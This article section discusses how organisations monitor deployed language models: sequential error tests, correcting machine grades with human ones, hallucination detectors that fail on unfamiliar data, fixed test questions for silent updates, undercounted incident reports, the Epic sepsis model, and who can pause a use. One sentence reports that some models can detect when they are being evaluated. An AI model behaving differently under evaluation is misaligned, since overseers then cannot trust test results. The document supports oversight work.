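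Engineers have used such tests to inspect factory output since the 1950s. In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) proposes applying the same approach to deployed language models, but warns that their outputs are not independent, because users adapt to earlier answers and the documents the model retrieves change. If errors come in clusters, false alarms will be more frequent than these figures suggest.

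Rare but serious uses, such as answers about appeals, need a separate sample.

### Fewer human grades

At ten minutes each, grading 50 answers takes one person more than a full working day. A language model can grade thousands cheaply, but it makes mistakes of its own. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a small number of human grades to correct the machine's. In its simplest form, the calculation is

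error rate = machine's rate on the large sample + (human rate − machine's rate) on the small sample

Suppose the machine marks 6% of 1,000 answers as wrong. People and the machine then both grade another 100 answers, and people find 4 errors while the machine finds 7. The corrected estimate is 6% + (4% − 7%) = 3%. The correction removes the machine's average bias even if the machine grades poorly, but poor grading makes the estimate noisier. The method therefore gives the machine's grades less weight when they have recently been a poor match for the human grades.

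Adding machine grades to human grades sped up detection modestly in a published test by Zhang and colleagues. They monitored a small language model that answered benchmark questions, with one human grade and 15 machine grades at each step. They made the questions harder from step 200, and the model's average error passed the permitted limit at step 280. With human grades alone, the alarm came at about step 530; adding machine grades moved it to about step 500. With GPT-4.1 as the machine grader, it came at about step 450, roughly a third less delay than with human grades alone. False alarms stayed below the 15% target. In a separate test on images, a method that used no human grades never raised the alarm.

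Their alarm responds to the average error since monitoring began, so it can be very slow to detect a decline in a system with a long good record. If the error rate is 1% for 1,000 days and then jumps to 3%, the average takes another 1,000 days to reach 2%. An office could restart the average regularly, or run a cumulative-sum test on the corrected grades, which keeps a long good record from offsetting new errors.

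### Detectors for single answers

An audit measures an error rate, usually after people have acted on the answers. A hallucination detector scores each answer, so in principle it can warn a clerk before they act on a wrong one.

One method is repeated sampling, in which software asks the model the same question several times and groups the answers by meaning. Five different phone numbers for the same legal-aid clinic suggest that the model is guessing. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) reports that this costs five to ten times as much as a single answer. It does not help when the model gives the same wrong number every time.

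Another method uses a model's internal activity as it writes. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers on this activity to spot invented names, dates and citations. On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, their best detector scored 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while repeated sampling scored 0.71. When set to wrongly flag 10% of genuine details, the detector caught about 70% of the invented ones.

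Suppose an office's answers contain 1,000 such details, 30 of them invented. The detector would flag 21 invented details and 97 genuine ones, so fewer than one flag in five would be right. Obeso and colleagues consider this insufficient for high-stakes use. When they used the detector to block doubtful answers, meaningfully reducing hallucinations meant losing about half of the correct answers.

Customers of commercial models usually can't see the internal activity that such detectors need. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) presents a method that also needs this access, because it measures how heavily a model's attention concentrates on a few tokens. Rathmayr and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the source documents, the question and the finished answer to a separate open model and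 reading that model's internal activity. This scored 0.88 to 0.89 on answers from six models, including GPT-4. Asking the same open models whether the answer was supported scored 0.42 to 0.73, although with a single untuned prompt.

An office has to choose a threshold before it can act on a detector's scores, and a threshold chosen in one context often fails in another. In *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild*, Noël (2026) tested a detector for wrong commands by AI agents and warns that its thresholds do not carry over to other models or substantially different tools. One setting of the detector caught 98.2% of the wrong commands. But only 23.6% of its flags were correct, so it must have flagged about 900 of the 1,000 commands tested, and flagging that many at random would have caught about 90% of the wrong ones.

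Much of the problem is that error rates vary by task. In *HalluScan* (2026), models hallucinated in 93% of science answers but only 2.5% of common-sense answers, and thresholds set on the science answers were nearly useless on the common-sense ones. Noël recommends resetting the threshold with 50 to 100 graded examples from each new setting. But if 2% of outputs are wrong, 100 examples contain about two errors, far too few to set a threshold.

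*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) found that hallucination detectors based on a model's internal signals performed close to chance outside the data they were trained on. Even on familiar data, a crude rule that called every answer to one type of task a hallucination scored 0.71, compared with 0.73 to 0.75 for versions of a leading method. The detectors may therefore have learned to recognise the type of task more than the error. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) found that different subjects activate different hallucination-linked parts of a model, which may be one reason the detectors fail on unfamiliar data.

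*CHORD* (2026) reports that detectors trained on one model's internal activity fell to near-random accuracy when applied to another's. Obeso and colleagues' detectors scored only 0.02 to 0.04 lower when judging text from other models. The two results are compatible because Obeso and colleagues ran that text through the model each detector was trained on, so the kind of internal activity stayed the same.

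Detectors have more trouble with a new task. Those of Rathmayr and colleagues scored 0.84 to 0.94 on question answering in a second dataset, but only 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries, even though their training data had included summaries. Use-case drift can therefore weaken a detector just when the office needs it. A detector tuned on questions about forms will still produce scores for questions about housing eligibility, and the office may mistake a low number of flags for accuracy. When the task mix changes, the office should retest the detector along with the chatbot.

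### Fixed questions and silent updates

Fixed test questions are the simplest way to detect an unannounced model update. In an audit, the error rate may rise because claimants are asking harder questions. But if an office sends the same 500 questions every week and the error rate rises, the questions can't be the cause, so the office can look for a change in the model, its settings or the documents it retrieves.

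The office should compare the answers one by one. For example, accuracy might fall from 98% to 96% because 15 answers went from right to wrong and 5 went from wrong to right. If the system had not changed, a split at least that uneven would happen about 4% of the time. That justifies a closer look, but an office that tests weekly should expect about two such false alarms a year. Answers also vary from run to run without any update, so the office should first ask the questions several times in one week to learn how many answers normally change.

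Accuracy can also stay the same while the output changes considerably. Bajaj cites a study of AI agents in which accuracy stayed between 86% and 88% over five rounds of testing while the variety of outputs fell by a factor of 6.5. It is therefore worth recording answer length, how often the model declines to answer, and which sources it cites.

Fixed questions can't reveal use-case drift. The benefits office's result stayed at 98% even as use of its system drifted. A developer who sees the questions may also tune the system to them, as happened in Alaska. Rao and colleagues note that some models can detect when they are being evaluated, so the questions should look like ordinary requests and be mixed in with real ones. The office should regularly replace some of the questions but keep enough old ones to allow comparison with earlier results.

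### Why incident reports undercount

Incident reports can reveal harms that no test covers, but they are a poor measure of how common those harms are, as VA's empty search showed. If people notice 30% of harmful errors, trace half of those to the AI system and report 20% of the errors they trace, only 3% of harmful errors lead to a report that mentions AI.

Participants in the NIST workshops said that people often have little incentive to report incidents and that monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. Some did not know where to report bad model behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Rao and colleagues add that incident databases use different criteria and that "AI incident" has no clear definition. Pop-up surveys don't solve the reporting problem, because most people ignore them and those who respond tend to be unhappy.

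The number of reports can also rise when nothing has got worse. If a hospital teaches its staff to recognise AI errors and twice as many of them report what they see, the count doubles. A manager who treats the count as a measure of safety will conclude that the training made the hospital more dangerous. Reports are more useful for finding new kinds of error, which the office can look for in its audits.

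### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals faced these problems before language models. Hundreds of US hospitals used a model from Epic, a large supplier of hospital records software, to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. In 2021 a University of Michigan team published an independent test of the model on about 38,000 hospital stays. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. It scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

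Daily alerts at 24 hospitals also rose by 43% when Covid-19 arrived in spring 2020, even though the hospitals had about a third fewer patients. Counting alerts would have revealed this within days, without anyone checking a diagnosis. But a count could not have shown whether the extra alerts were wrong, because many Covid patients really were in danger. To find that out, someone had to compare the alerts with what happened to the patients.

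Epic released a revised version of its sepsis model in 2022, with a different definition of when sepsis begins, and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it. Training on local data should make the model fit each hospital better. It also makes one hospital's accuracy figures weaker evidence about another's version, so each hospital has more reason to monitor its own.

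### Blind spots

Staff who use unapproved tools leave nothing in the organisation's logs. Rao and colleagues note that employees with an approved tool may still take some questions to a personal account. An anonymous survey can give a rough idea of how many do. Network records can show visits to chatbot sites from office computers, but not from people's own phones. If a hospital blocks clinical prompts and they disappear from its logs, the block may have worked, or doctors may be entering the same prompts elsewhere. Updates to ordinary software can also add AI features, and workshop participants were unsure when such features are too minor to monitor.

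Monitoring misses some errors because nobody can establish the right answer. Audits, detectors and fixed questions all need correct answers for comparison, and Rao and colleagues report that after deployment these are often late, expensive or unavailable. If a chatbot ranks job applicants, the council sees how its hires perform but not how the rejected applicants would have performed. It could get some evidence by also interviewing one randomly chosen rejected applicant for each job. If these applicants are often as good as those the chatbot ranked highest, the ranking is adding little.

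Harm may also appear long after the error, as when a doctor prescribes from a faulty note months later, so a first quarter without reported harm is weak evidence of safety. A hospital can mark every AI-drafted note with the date and model version so that investigators can trace an error and find other notes from the same version. It can also recheck a sample of old notes without waiting for harm to appear.

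Harm is also hard to notice when each person loses only a little. If a benefits chatbot causes 10,000 families to each claim $5 a month too little, they lose $600,000 a year in total, and perhaps none of them complains.

### Who can stop a use

Monitoring protects people only if someone acts on the results. One workshop participant asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" Rao and colleagues list this as an open question.

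Pausing a use should be easier than restarting it. Any employee should be able to stop using the system for a task and report why. The person responsible for the record of approved uses should be able to suspend a use across the organisation the same day, without a manager's permission. Restarting it should require new test results and approval from someone whose targets don't depend on the system. Workshop participants doubted that organisations' internal compliance checks can always be trusted. A manager who has promised savings from a chatbot is not well placed to judge whether an alarm is false.

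This asymmetry exists because an unnecessary pause usually does much less harm than a missed fault. Suppose a pause takes 20 hours of staff time, and a real fault left running does as much harm as losing 200 hours. A pause is then worthwhile if the alarm has more than a 10% chance of being real. The calculation is different for a system that people rely on in emergencies, because pausing it can itself cause harm.

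The person in charge can often respond to an alarm without switching the whole system off. Xie lists recalibration, an audit, human review and suspending a single feature among the possible responses. The benefits office could block questions about eligibility and keep the chatbot for questions about forms. But it would still need people who can answer the eligibility questions, and it may have none left if it cut those jobs to pay for the chatbot.
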